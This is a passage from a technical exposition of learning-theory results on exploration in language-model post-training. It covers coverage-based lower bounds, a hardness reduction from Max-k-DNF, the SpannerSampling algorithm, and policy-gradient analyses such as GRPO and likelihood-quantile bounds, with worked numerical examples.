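The first alternative is needed because the learner in the proof may submit any response on the list for scoring, even one it has not drawn, and so could have every response scored. For text, the list is far too long for this, so only the second alternative matters in practice.

The proof uses a single prompt. The base model almost always gives a *null response* with reward 0. With a small probability p, it gives a hidden response with reward 1, where p is the larger of 1/C* and exp(−1/(2β)). The remaining responses have reward 0 and the base model never generates them. They are included only to stop the learner from guessing which response is the hidden one. The hidden response's feature vector θ* points in a random direction in d-dimensional space, and every other response has a feature vector of zero. The reward of every response y equals ⟨θ*, φ(y)⟩,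 where φ(y) is its feature vector, so the policy class contains the optimal policy, as the theory requires.

Until the learner draws the hidden response, it sees only null responses, whose features and rewards are all zero. These carry no information about θ* or about which response is hidden, so each request is a guess. If the learner stopped then, its final policy would also be a guess, and would on average give the hidden response a probability of at most 1/(|Y| − 1). The best possible objective is at least 1/2, and such a policy usually falls short of the best by more than 1/4. The learner therefore has to find the hidden response, which it can do in two ways.

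It can keep drawing from the base model, which takes 1/p draws on average. Or it can try other parameters, in the hope of finding a policy that favours the hidden response. Under π_θ the probability of that response is

p · exp(s/β) / (1 − p + p · exp(s/β)), with s = ⟨θ, θ*⟩.

The number s measures how closely the learner's guess aligns with the hidden direction. In high dimensions, two independently chosen directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so s is almost always close to zero. It exceeds β with probability at most exp(−β²d/2), and when it is below β, the factor exp(s/β) is less than e. Each sampling query therefore succeeds with probability at most a constant times p + exp(−β²d/2), and adding up these probabilities over all queries proves the theorem.

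With β = 0.05 and d = 8,000, both exponentials equal e^10, or about 22,000. If C* is at least that large, the base model gives the hidden response with probability 0.000045. A typical guess at θ has |s| of about 0.011, which changes the odds by about 25% up or down. To make the hidden response as likely as the null one, the learner would need s = 0.5.

The learner needs little feedback here. It can sample from the base model, ignore every response whose features are zero, and have only the hidden response scored. This takes about 22,000 sampling queries and one feedback query.

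The bound behaves oddly when β changes and d stays the same:

| β | d | exp(β²d/2) | exp(1/(2β)) | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8,000 | 2 × 10^17 | 148 | 148 |
| 0.05 | 8,000 | 22,000 | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| 0.02 | 8,000 | 5 | 72 billion | 5 |

The bound in the last row does not rule out finding a response with a probability of one in 72 billion after a handful of draws. It is this weak because the proof counts every guess with s above β as a success. Averaging the probability of success over all directions of θ* gives a stronger bound, since the average of exp(s/β) is at most exp(1/(2β²d)). For β = 0.02 and d = 8,000 that is only 1.17, so trying other parameters barely improves on drawing from the base model, and the search still takes tens of billions of draws. The example is therefore hard whenever d is well above 1/β², a weaker condition than the d ≥ 1/β³ under which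 the first exponential drops out of the theorem.

The second exponential imposes a more lasting limit. With rewards of at most 1, the coverage coefficient can be as large as exp(1/β), which is about 485 million at β = 0.05. The theorem's bound is at most the square root of that figure, about 22,000. In their introduction, Foster and colleagues omit the factor of one half from the exponent, which makes the bound look stronger than the one they prove.

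### Scoring only what a trained policy produces

The learner that waits for the hidden response draws responses and discards most of them before anyone scores them, which online DPO and XPO never do. Foster and colleagues define *proper exploration* as exploration in which every scored response is drawn from some policy π_θ in the class being trained. The learner may choose θ in any way, using all the data it has seen so far. But if it draws 64 candidates and sends only the two most unusual to an annotator, those two no longer follow the distribution of any policy in the class, and the exploration is improper.

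A method that chooses its next policy by minimising a training loss over the class, and then has that policy's responses scored, explores properly however ingenious the loss may be. This describes online DPO, XPO and their relatives. The second theorem states that, under an assumption called the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, no proper method can achieve both of the following on every problem with linear softmax policies and rewards of at most 1:

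- a number of feedback queries polynomial in d, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure;
- a running time polynomial in d, exp(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ.

The time limit allows for exp(1/β), the largest value the coverage coefficient can take, so the learner has time to draw from the base model until rare responses turn up. The learner also has the strong oracle. Its exploration policies must belong to the class, but its final policy can take any form. SpannerSampling, which explores with policies outside the class, stays within both limits.

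#### The assumption

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that all its clauses hold. Each clause involves three variables, as in "A or B or not C". Trying every assignment takes time that doubles with each additional variable. The randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis states that no algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can solve 3-SAT in time 2^(o(n)) on formulas with n clauses, where o(n) stands for any quantity that grows more slowly than n. This includes algorithms that miss an existing solution up to half the time, provided they never claim that an unsolvable formula has one.

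The hypothesis is unproven, and it is stronger than the more familiar assumption that such puzzles have no polynomial-time algorithm. The proof requires the stronger assumption because it uses smaller values of β as the number of features grows, which makes exp(1/β) grow faster than any polynomial in d. An algorithm that slow would not contradict the weaker assumption.

#### From a logic puzzle to a language model

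The proof uses a related problem, *Max-k-DNF*. Its clauses use "and" where 3-SAT uses "or", so "A and B and not C" holds only if all three variables have the right value. Each clause has k variables, and the task is to find an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. A random assignment satisfies any particular clause with probability 2^(−k). Foster and colleagues prove that, under the hypothesis, even approximating the maximum is hard. When k is a large enough multiple of log d, no fast algorithm can distinguish formulas with d variables in which some assignment satisfies a fraction 1/d of the clauses from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 1/d^c, for any constant c above 1.

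They turn such a formula into a training problem as follows:

1. There is one prompt, one response for each of the m clauses, and a null response.
2. There is one feature for each variable. In the features of a clause's response, a variable that the clause needs to be true has the value 1/k, one that it needs to be false has −1/k, and all others have 0. The clause "A and B and not C" becomes (1/3, 1/3, −1/3). The null response has features of zero.
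3. A parameter θ contains one number between −1 and 1 for each variable, so its signs spell out an assignment.
4. The hidden parameter θ* is the best assignment for the formula, and the reward of a response is ⟨θ*, φ(y)⟩. A clause that θ* satisfies has reward 1, and each variable with the wrong value lowers the reward by 2/k.
5. The base model gives the null response with probability 1 − exp(−1/β) and divides the rest equally among the clauses.

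A policy π_θ multiplies the base probability of each clause's response by exp(⟨θ, φ(y)⟩/β) before rescaling. If θ is an assignment that satisfies the clause, this factor is exp(1/β), which exactly cancels the small probability in step 5 and leaves the response with a weight of 1/m. If a single variable has the wrong sign, the weight is smaller by a factor of at least exp(1/(kβ)). The proof chooses β small enough to make this factor very large. When each clause has k = 10 variables and a tenth of the clauses can hold at once, β is about 0.002, and one wrong variable divides the weight by about 10^22.

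The probability that π_θ produces anything except the null response is therefore at most about twice the fraction of clauses that the signs of θ satisfy. A policy that does not already encode a good assignment returns the null response nearly every time, and that response always has zero reward. A proper learner thus has to find a good assignment before it can get informative feedback.

The formal argument supposes that a fast and feedback-efficient proper learner exists and uses it to solve Max-k-DNF. Somebody who has a formula, but doesn't know its best assignment, can still run the learner on the corresponding training problem. The probabilities of every policy follow from the formula, so this person can simulate the sampling oracle. The true rewards depend on the unknown θ*, so the simulation answers every feedback query with zero. There are then two cases:

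- At some point the learner explores with a policy that has a reasonable chance of producing a clause's response. The signs of that policy's parameters already form a good assignment.
- The learner never does so. Nearly everything it submits for scoring is then the null response, for which zero is the correct reward, so the learner behaves as it would in the real problem and ends with a nearly optimal policy. The optimal policy gives the clauses a total probability of at least half the fraction that can hold at once, and the final policy must come close to this. Its parameters again form a good assignment.

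In both cases, a fast learner would give a fast algorithm for a problem that is believed to have none. If the learner's final policy lies outside the class, one can first fit a linear softmax policy to samples from that policy in polynomial time.

The argument depends on the limit on feedback. A "reasonable chance" means a probability of about 1/(4N), where N is the number of feedback queries, because a learner whose chance of producing a clause's response is lower than that is unlikely to submit it by accident in N queries. The more feedback the learner uses, the worse the assignment that can be extracted from it.

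A learner that may discard responses needs far fewer scores to solve the same problem. It can set θ to random assignments, and about one draw in 2^k then returns a clause's response, or about one in a thousand for k = 10. It discards the null responses and requests scores only for the others. Roughly d scores from clauses with independent features determine θ* through a system of linear equations. A proper learner could make the same draws, but it would also have to request a score for every null response, which for k = 10 means about a thousand for each clause's response. For any fixed polynomial limit on feedback, the proof uses a k large enough that 2^k exceeds the limit.

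### What follows for XPO

XPO explores properly and, with numerical rewards, uses little feedback. But if the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can carry out XPO's optimisation step in polynomial time for linear softmax policies in general. Xie and colleagues had left open whether one could. The difficulty must lie in choosing the next θ, since the strong oracle can sample from a policy in one query.

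A better bonus than XPO's will not help if the method still scores whatever its current policy produces and keeps a comparable guarantee. Online DPO is consistent with the theorem because it does not use feedback efficiently.

### Earlier gaps between data and computation

Problems that need little data but a lot of computation were already known in other parts of reinforcement learning. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, 2022) considers a learner that makes a sequence of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. It assumes that the best total reward still attainable from any situation is a linear function of a few known features. A polynomial number of queries is then enough to learn a good strategy, but no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless NP = RP, which would give 3-SAT and many similar problems fast randomised algorithms. The proof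 converts a logical formula with at most one solution into a decision problem. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) strengthens the result by showing that, under the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, the running time must grow exponentially with the number of features and of decisions. Kane, Lovett and colleagues describe the original gap as quite surprising, because the corresponding problem without exploration is linear regression, which is easy in both data and computation.

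Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) show in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* that exploration itself can make a problem computationally hard. They construct problems in which the learner sees complex observations that each correspond to one of a smaller number of hidden states. If recovering a hidden pattern of bits from noisy data is as hard as cryptographers assume, no learner can efficiently find a good strategy for these problems, even with an oracle that instantly solves the associated prediction task. They argue that such results are more meaningful than ordinary hardness proofs because supervised learning is often not the bottleneck in practice.

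The sampling oracle applies the same idea to language models by assuming that the part that works well in practice takes little computation. The language-model theorems show that the problem remains hard even in a much simpler setting. The learner sees one prompt, makes one decision about which response to give, and knows exactly what follows from it. It also starts with a base model, which it does not have in the earlier problems.

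### Where the theorems apply

Both theorems show that hard problems exist, but neither implies that a given training run is one of them. The hidden-response example depends on the learner having nothing else to learn from. Suppose we add a second, easier prompt on which the base model gives a response with the same features θ* half the time. A few draws on the easy prompt reveal θ*. The learner can then output the policy π_θ*, which answers the original prompt correctly more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.05, without ever drawing the hidden response. The coverage coefficient is still about 22,000, because it is a maximum over prompts and responses. It limits what an algorithm can guarantee across all problems with that coefficient, but it may greatly overstate how much sampling a problem needs when its prompts share useful features.

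Averaging over prompts, as Huang and colleagues do, only partly solves this. If the response in question has a probability of one in a billion on 1% of the prompts, the average inverse probability is at least ten million, regardless of the other prompts. Some lower bounds for policy gradient use a likelihood quantile instead, which is less sensitive to a few extreme prompts.

The first theorem also depends on the learner not seeing the probabilities of responses, which real training systems routinely compute. In the hidden-response example, the probability of the null response under π_θ depends on s, the alignment between θ and θ*. A learner that saw this probability exactly could work out s from a single null response. One draw from the base model and d draws with different parameters would give it enough equations to solve for θ*. With β = 0.025 and d = 64,000, that is about 64,000 sampling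 queries, compared with the theorem's 485 million. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that log-probabilities could give the learner more information and leave the question open. The example remains hard under the weak oracle even if the learner sees probabilities, because it can draw only from the base model, whose probabilities do not depend on θ*.

The theorem on proper exploration doesn't have this weakness. Foster and colleagues note that its proof still works if the learner sees the log-probability of every response it draws. The simulation can compute these log-probabilities from the formula, and the true rewards are the only thing it cannot supply.

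This theorem describes how computing time grows as problems get larger, but it gives no figure for a model of a particular size. Its features come from a logic puzzle built to be hard, whereas the features of a trained network might make XPO's objective easy to minimise. Gradient descent could then succeed on the problems that developers care about, just as 3-SAT solvers handle many large practical formulas. The theorem also applies only to exploration with linear softmax policies. Foster and colleagues suggest that a training method that produces policies of another form might explore efficiently, for instance by using a different penalty for departing from the base model. They do not know whether such a method exists.

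The theorem's practical importance depends on how much time or money it takes to score a response. When scoring only requires comparing a final number with the known answer, developers can score every response they draw. A proper method may then use as many feedback queries as sampling queries, and the theorem no longer rules anything out. The theorem matters when human annotators or slow proof checkers do the scoring, because screening responses first could save most of that time or money.

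## An algorithm whose cost matches the lower bound

*SpannerSampling*, the algorithm that Foster and colleagues propose, draws many responses from the base model and requests scores for only a small share of them. It leaves the base model unchanged and learns only d weights θ, one per feature, which it uses to predict rewards. It works with pairs of responses because the assumption that the optimal policy is a linear softmax policy determines rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Under this assumption, the difference in reward between two responses y and y′ to the same prompt is exactly ⟨θ*, φ(y) − φ(y′)⟩ for an unknown θ*. The algorithm first collects a set of informative pairs and then explores using the reward learned from them.

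### Paying only for unfamiliar pairs

In the first phase, the algorithm takes a prompt and draws a pair of responses to it from the base model. It computes the difference in their features, v = φ(y) − φ(y′), and compares v with the differences for pairs that have already been scored. If v is different enough from these, the algorithm requests scores for both responses and moves on to the next prompt. Otherwise it discards the pair and draws another. If a fixed number of pairs all fail this test, it gives up on the prompt without requesting any scores.

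The *elliptical norm* measures how unfamiliar a difference is. It is the square root of v · Σ⁻¹v, where

Σ = λI + the sum of v vᵀ over all pairs scored so far.

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant that gives the calculation a starting point. Σ is a d-by-d matrix that records how much data the learner has in each direction of the feature space, and the norm is small in directions with a lot of data. If the learner fits θ to the scored pairs by least squares, its prediction for the reward difference of a new pair is wrong by at most the pair's elliptical norm times roughly R_max·√d. The algorithm therefore sets its threshold, ν, at about β/(R_max·√d), so that the prediction is within β of the truth whenever the pair's norm is below ν.

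Suppose proofs have two features, one for whether they use induction and one for whether they use a certain lemma. Let λ = 1 and ν = 0.5. The first pair differs only in the use of induction, so v = (1, 0). Σ is still the identity matrix, so the norm is 1 and the learner requests the scores. It also requests scores for the next two pairs of this kind, which have norms of 0.71 and 0.58. The fourth has a norm of exactly 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold, so the learner discards it and every later pair of this kind, however many the base model produces. A pair that differs only in the lemma, v = (0, 1), still has a norm of 1, so the learner requests its scores even if the base model produces such a pair only once in a million draws. Before any such pair is scored, a mixed difference such as (0.6, 0.8) has a norm of 0.85, because most of its length lies in the unexplored direction.

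The number of paid pairs is bounded whatever directions turn up. Each paid pair multiplies the determinant of Σ by 1 plus its squared norm, a factor of more than 1.25 in this example, so after n paid pairs the determinant exceeds 1.25^n. If no difference is longer than 1, each pair also adds at most 1 to the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ, so the determinant is at most (1 + n/2)². The exponential bound overtakes the quadratic one at n = 23 (169 against 156), so the learner can pay for at most 22 pairs.

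With d features, the quadratic becomes a polynomial of degree d, and the limit on scored pairs becomes about d/ν², up to a logarithm. Substituting the algorithm's threshold for ν gives R_max²·d²/β². For d = 10, R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.03, and the learner scores roughly 1,000 pairs in each of ten directions, or 10,000 in all. It needs this many because the theory allows for noisy scores. The rule depends only on features, so the learner would score 1,000 near-identical pairs even if an exact verifier gave the same answer every time.

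### Where coverage enters

Drawing more pairs requires no feedback and reduces the risk of missing unfamiliar responses. If the optimal policy produces some kind of response with probability q, the base model produces it with probability at least q/C, where C is the coverage coefficient. If the learner draws n pairs for a prompt and finds none unfamiliar, then unfamiliar pairs probably have a probability of at most about 1/n under the base model, and the optimal policy produces unfamiliar responses at most about C/n of the time. With C = 22,000 and n = 2.2 million, that bound is about 1%.

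A similar argument applies to prompts the learner has not seen. Only a bounded number of prompts can reveal anything unfamiliar. If at most 10,000 of the first million do, a new prompt from the same source has at most about a 1% chance of doing so.

The scored pairs make up the *spanner*, a term from earlier work on linear decision problems for a small set of actions whose features cover those of every other action. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, used spanners to explore among millions of actions, and the data and computation needed did not depend on the number of actions. Foster and colleagues point out that this line of work assumes a routine that can find the action with the highest linear score. For text, such a routine would have to search all possible responses. SpannerSampling needs only samples from the base model, but its guarantee is weaker because its spanner covers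 most of what the optimal policy would produce and may miss responses that policy rarely gives.

### Exploring with a truncated reward

After the first phase the predicted reward differences are accurate to within β on familiar pairs. With a KL penalty, the shortfall in the objective is about the squared error divided by β, so an error of β leaves a shortfall of up to about β. A smaller shortfall requires more data on the responses that the learned policy prefers. The second phase collects these data by repeating five steps:

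1. Fit θ by least squares to the reward differences of all pairs scored so far, including those in the spanner.
2. Take a new prompt, draw a comparison response y′ from the base model and request its score.
3. For any other response y, predict its advantage over y′ as ⟨θ, φ(y) − φ(y′)⟩ if the elliptical norm of the difference is at most ν, and as zero if it is larger.
4. Draw a response from the base model reweighted by the exponential of this advantage divided by β, and request its score.
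5. Add the new pair to the data and return to the first step.

The algorithm returns a mixture of the policies from step 4. For each response, it picks one of these policies at random and samples from it.

Setting uncertain advantages to zero in step 3 is the *truncation*, and Foster and colleagues believe that policies of this kind are new. XPO is optimistic and favours responses whose rewards might turn out to be high, whereas a truncated policy gives an unfamiliar response no extra weight. The algorithm can be this cautious because the first phase has already made most of the valuable responses familiar.

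#### Reweighting by rejection

The reweighted model in step 4 has no parameters of its own, so the algorithm imitates it by *rejection sampling*. It draws a response from the base model, accepts it with probability proportional to its weight, and repeats until it accepts one.

Suppose the base model writes a good response once in a thousand draws, and the good response has weight 1,000 while every other response has weight 1. The average weight is about 2, so the reweighted model should write the good response about half the time. Rejection sampling achieves this by always accepting the good response and accepting any other with probability 1/1,000. A million draws then yield about 1,000 good responses and 999 others, which is about 500 draws per accepted response. The largest ratio between a response's reweighted probability and its base probability is also about 500, and the number of draws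 rejection sampling needs always depends on that ratio.

The largest ratio is the coverage coefficient for the optimal policy, but it can be far larger for a policy with the wrong θ. Suppose that β = 0.1 and all responses are equally good, so the optimal policy is the base model itself and the coverage coefficient is 1. Suppose also that, for lack of data, the fitted reward is 0.9 too high for a kind of response that has probability one in 10,000 under the base model. Those responses then get a weight of e^9, or about 8,100. The reweighted model gives them 45% of the probability, and each accepted response takes about 4,500 draws instead of one.

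Truncation prevents this by replacing uncertain advantages with zero. The predicted advantages that remain are within β of the true ones, so their weights are wrong by at most a factor of e. The average weight can be wrong by another factor of e. The zeros can also lower the average, but by at most half if the optimal policy gives at least half its probability to familiar responses. The largest ratio is therefore at most 2e², or about 15, times the coverage coefficient. This bound holds for most prompts and comparison responses even while θ is still inaccurate. For this, the learner needs only the base model, which is the weak oracle in the lower bounds.

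#### Exploring outside the class

Both phases explore improperly. In the first, the learner submits only some of its draws for scoring. In the second, the cut-off at ν makes a response's weight jump as its features change, which a linear score generally cannot do. The algorithm is therefore not subject to the result that proper exploration cannot achieve both low feedback and polynomial running time. Apart from drawing samples, it only solves least-squares problems, inverts a matrix and calculates weighted sums.

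### The guarantee and its price

Foster and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings and with probability at least 1 − δ, the average policy in the returned mixture has a KL-regularised objective within ε of the best possible. Ignoring constants and logarithms, including those that depend on δ, the cost is

- feedback queries: (R_max²/β) · d² / min(ε, β);
- sampling queries: C · (R_max²/β²) · (feedback queries)²;
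- prompts: (R_max⁴/β³) · d²/ε.

The minimum in the feedback bound reflects the two phases. Building the spanner takes about R_max²·d²/β² scores, and the later exploration takes about R_max²·d²/(βε). The larger of the two dominates, and neither contains the coverage coefficient.

For R_max = 1, the formulas give these budgets:

| d | β | ε | Feedback queries | Prompts | Sampling queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
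| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10^4 | 10^6 | 10^10 · C |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10^5 | 10^7 | 10^12 · C |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4 × 10^4 | 1.6 × 10^7 | 6.4 × 10^11 · C |
| 4,096 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.7 × 10^9 | 1.7 × 10^11 | 2.8 × 10^20 · C |

In the first row, the second phase runs for about 10^4 rounds of about C samples each, so nearly all of the 10^10·C draws come from the first phase. Even with C = 1, a training run that draws 8,000 responses per step would need 1.25 million steps to reach 10^10 draws. The theorem fixes the number of prompts and of pairs per prompt in advance, so with those settings the algorithm makes nearly all the draws even if the problem turns out to be easy.

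The saving in feedback depends on β. Suppose there is a single prompt with one correct response. At β = ε = 0.1, the base model meets the guarantee without training unless its probability of producing the correct response exceeds about 1 in 13,000. In that case, scoring every draw from the base model finds the response after at most about 13,000 scores on average, hardly more than the 10,000 in the table. At β = ε = 0.05, the guarantee also covers a response with a base probability of one in a million. Finding it by scoring every draw takes about a million scores, against 40,000 for SpannerSampling. But SpannerSampling then has a sampling budget of 6 × 10^17 draws, compared with about a million for scoring every draw. Part of the extra sampling is needed for a guarantee that holds for every prompt and every direction of the feature space, which a search for one known kind of success does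 not provide.

XPO's feedback bound is d²/ε². SpannerSampling's bound is lower when ε is smaller than β and higher when ε is larger. For example, when d = 10, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.01, XPO's bound is 10^4 and SpannerSampling's is 10^6.

If annotators compare responses instead of scoring them, only the loss in step 1 of the algorithm has to change. Foster and colleagues state that the amount of feedback needed then grows by a factor exponential in R_max, the same kind of factor that appears in XPO's guarantee for comparisons.

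#### What "polynomial" means here

The theorem gives a running time polynomial in the number of features, the coverage coefficient, 1/β, 1/ε and log(1/δ). Doubling the number of features multiplies the feedback bound by 4 and the sampling bound by 16. Halving β and ε together multiplies the feedback bound by 4 and the sampling bound by 64. An exponential-time algorithm would become impractical after a few such doublings, whereas this one's requirements grow at a predictable rate. A polynomial bound can still be too large to be practical at sizes of interest, as it clearly is in the last row of the table. The polynomial also depends on the coverage coefficient, which can itself be as large as exp(R_max/β).

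The algorithm matches the lower bound on sampling in the same loose sense, because both bounds grow in proportion to the coverage coefficient as long as the coefficient stays below the exponential limits in the lower bound. The other factors differ greatly. For β = 0.1 and d = 1,000, the lower bound is at most about 148 samples, while SpannerSampling's budget is 10^18 times the coverage coefficient. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the polynomial factors can be reduced. Their two theorems together show that coverage determines whether exploration is feasible in this framework, but they give little indication of how many samples a good algorithm would need on a particular problem.

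### A search for every answer

Ordinary training changes a model's parameters until it produces good responses in a single draw. SpannerSampling leaves the base model unchanged and returns a procedure for filtering its output. Each time a user sends a prompt, the procedure draws responses from the base model and rejects them until it accepts one, which takes about as many draws as the coverage coefficient.

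The constants are large here too. The sampler first estimates the average weight from a batch of base-model responses, then draws up to that many more until it accepts one. With the paper's settings and 10^4 exploration rounds, the two batches can total about 5,000 times the coverage coefficient. If the coefficient is 1,000, one answer can take 5 million draws. Less conservative settings could surely reduce the number of draws, but it would still be proportional to the coverage coefficient.

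Fine-tuning an ordinary language model on many answers generated by the finished policy might avoid this computation, but the theorem doesn't cover that step. Retraining only the last layer might not reproduce the finished policy, because a policy that reweights whole responses may have no equivalent that reweights one token at a time by a linear score of the same features. A more flexible model might come close.

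### Fixed features and an unknown setting

The algorithm uses the coverage coefficient to set how often the sampler accepts a response, but developers cannot compute this coefficient in advance. They could use its upper limit, exp(R_max/β), which is always safe but makes every answer require as many draws as in the worst case. If they guess too low, the sampler accepts the most heavily weighted responses less often than it should, and the resulting policy stays too close to the base model. A single obscure question that raises the coefficient also increases the number of draws for all the other questions.

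The features φ are fixed throughout, as they are in a language model when training changes only the last layer. If each of the H tokens in a response has its own d weights, the number of features becomes d·H and the feedback bound grows by a factor of H², which is 250,000 for responses of 500 tokens. A step-by-step version of the algorithm can replace the coverage coefficient with token-level coverage, under an additional assumption about the optimal policy.

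Foster and colleagues defend the linear model by citing evidence that fine-tuning a large network sometimes behaves like fitting a linear model on fixed features. That approximation has one feature for every trainable parameter, so a bound proportional to d² would be useless for a model with billions of parameters. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how theorists elsewhere replace the number of features with an *effective dimension*, which counts only the directions in which the data vary appreciably, and then treat very wide neural networks as if they were linear in this sense. The theory does not establish whether the effective dimension is small for a language model's responses, which is an empirical question.

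When training changes the features themselves, what counts as familiar changes too. Two proofs with similar features today may no longer be similar after an update, so the learner would have to check its old pairs again. Fitting the reward would also stop being a least-squares problem, and Foster and colleagues suggest that a theory might have to assume a routine that does the fitting. They call extending their work to non-linear policies perhaps the most important open question. They expect the extension to be fairly straightforward for classes with a bounded eluder dimension, the quantity that also limits the regret in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, but they are less sure about realistic classes such as transformers, the networks behind current language models. Their general idea of using extra samples to find representative responses before requesting feedback does not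 depend on linearity.

No direct extension of SpannerSampling to non-linear policies seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest theoretical work comes from general reinforcement learning and solves parts of the problem. *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (2026) replaces the elliptical norm with a measure of uncertainty that also applies to non-linear functions, but it assumes an oracle that computes this measure. For a large network, computing it could be as hard as the original problem. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) extends spanners to sequences of decisions in which each action has only one possible result, as adding a token to a text does. Its spanner consists of policies whose average features cover all relevant directions, but those features are again fixed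 and linear.

Foster and colleagues report no experiments with SpannerSampling. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) applies the elliptical norm to the internal activations of real language models to choose which responses to have checked, but without a guarantee like SpannerSampling's.

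## Analyses of policy gradient with outcome rewards

Most developers train language models with *policy gradient* methods, which use the basic loop of sampling, scoring and updating and are much simpler than SpannerSampling. The simplest version, REINFORCE, draws a response y from the current policy π_w and changes the parameters w to

w + η · r(y) · ∇log π_w(y).

Here η is the step size, and ∇log π_w(y) is the direction in which the log-probability of y rises fastest. Averaged over many draws, the step points in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. This section covers analyses of *outcome rewards*, which score only the finished response.

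Suppose one response is correct and has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and the policy gives the correct one probability p. When the learner draws the correct response, it takes the same step as supervised fine-tuning on that response. Any other draw leaves the parameters unchanged. In this case, policy gradient is supervised fine-tuning in which the learner must find each example itself, which takes 1/p draws on average.

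### Groups without a correct response

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used variant, draws a group of G responses to each prompt. It replaces the reward in the update with the *advantage*, which is the response's reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rare successes therefore get extra weight. If one response in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6, while each wrong response has an advantage of about −0.4. But when all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and, as Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) note in *F-GRPO*, the group provides no learning signal.

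The chance that a group contains no correct response is (1 − p)^G:

| Probability p of a correct response | Empty groups, G = 8 | Empty groups, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 53% |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 94% |
| 10^-6 | 99.9992% | 99.994% |

Larger groups are less often empty, but each one takes more draws. When p is small, it takes about 1/p draws on average to get the first useful group, whatever the group size. At p = 10^-6, that is about a million draws, whether in 125,000 groups of eight or about 15,600 groups of 64.

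This calculation covers a single prompt and assumes that p is constant. In practice, success on other prompts changes the parameters and may raise p. A theory of policy gradient therefore has to account for how much the learner can transfer from one prompt to another.

### Counting mistakes

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, answer this for a *linear autoregressive model*. Like the linear softmax policies of the earlier sections, it learns only a list of weights w for fixed features. But it scores one token at a time, as the last layer of a language model does:

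probability of next token v, proportional to exp(⟨w, φ(text so far, v)⟩).

A response has N tokens from a vocabulary of k tokens. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, which earns reward 1, and all other responses earn 0.

The central assumption is that some weight vector w* of length 1 scores the correct next token above every other token by at least a *margin* γ, at every position of every correct response. The features have length at most 1. Scaling up w* brings the probability of the correct response as close to 1 as desired. For N = 500, k = 100,000 and γ = 0.1, multiplying w* by 225 gives the whole response a probability above 99%. The assumption guarantees that a nearly perfect policy exists, and γ measures how hard that policy is to learn. A learner that receives the correct response after every mistake makes about 1/γ² mistakes in total, up to logarithmic factors, even if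 responses are long.

The most efficient algorithm in the paper uses this limit on mistakes. For each prompt it does the following:

1. Draw a response from the current policy and have it scored.
2. If it is wrong, draw up to m further responses, each with equal chance from the base model or from uniformly random text, and stop at the first correct one.
3. If a correct response has turned up, raise its log-probability, with a smaller step size when the gradient is large.

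Suppose the base model gives the correct response probability at least α on nearly all prompts. Setting m to about 1/α then gives each search a good chance of success. To bring the average probability of a wrong answer down to ε, the algorithm needs about 1/(γ²ε) prompts, and it scores the current policy's response to each one. It begins a search only after a mistake, which happens about 1/γ² times. The total number of reward queries is therefore about

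(1/α + 1/ε) / γ².

For α = 10^-3, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, this comes to 110,000. About 100 mistakes each lead to a search of up to 1,000 draws, and checking the current policy on 10,000 prompts accounts for the rest. A simpler version that scores only one response per prompt, always from the mixture in step 2, needs about 1/(αγ²ε), or 10 million. These figures leave out logarithmic factors, including a squared logarithm in the proof that is about 500 for N = 500 and k = 100,000.

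Step 2 also differs from ordinary practice because it keeps drawing from the original base model and from random text, so its update does not strictly follow the gradient of the average reward. Algorithms such as PPO partly correct for this by reweighting each response, and limit the correction to between 1/ζ and ζ. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that such a correction multiplies their bound by at most ζ².

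Their guarantee for training that draws only from the current policy is much weaker. After enough updates, the trained policy answers a random prompt correctly with probability at least 1 − ε, but this is guaranteed only with probability s − δ, where s is the base model's average probability of answering correctly and δ is a chosen small number. If the base model is right 30% of the time, the guarantee covers near-certain correct answers on just under 30% of prompts, which by itself does not imply any gain in average accuracy. The number of updates grows with N/γ⁴ instead of 1/γ². Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu expect that a better analysis could improve this rate.

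### The likelihood quantile

The learner can accept failure on a fraction ε of prompts, so the base model only has to do well on the rest. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu therefore define the *likelihood quantile* Q(ε) as the largest α for which the base model gives the correct response a probability below α on at most a fraction ε of prompts. Their general bound replaces 1/α with 1/Q, where Q is evaluated at slightly less than ε.

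Suppose the base model gives the correct response probability 0.5 on 96% of prompts, 0.001 on 3.5% and 10^-12 on the remaining 0.5%. With γ = 0.1 and ignoring logarithms, the cost is:

| Target error ε | Likelihood quantile Q(ε) | Reward queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 700 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 110,000 |
| 0.001 | 10^-12 | 10^14 |

The computation required rises steeply once the target error falls below 0.5%, because the learner then has to solve some of the hardest prompts. The bound stops growing at about k^N/γ², since a uniformly random response is correct on average once in k^N draws. For k = 100,000 and N = 20, this limit is 10^100 before dividing by γ², which is too large to be useful in practice.

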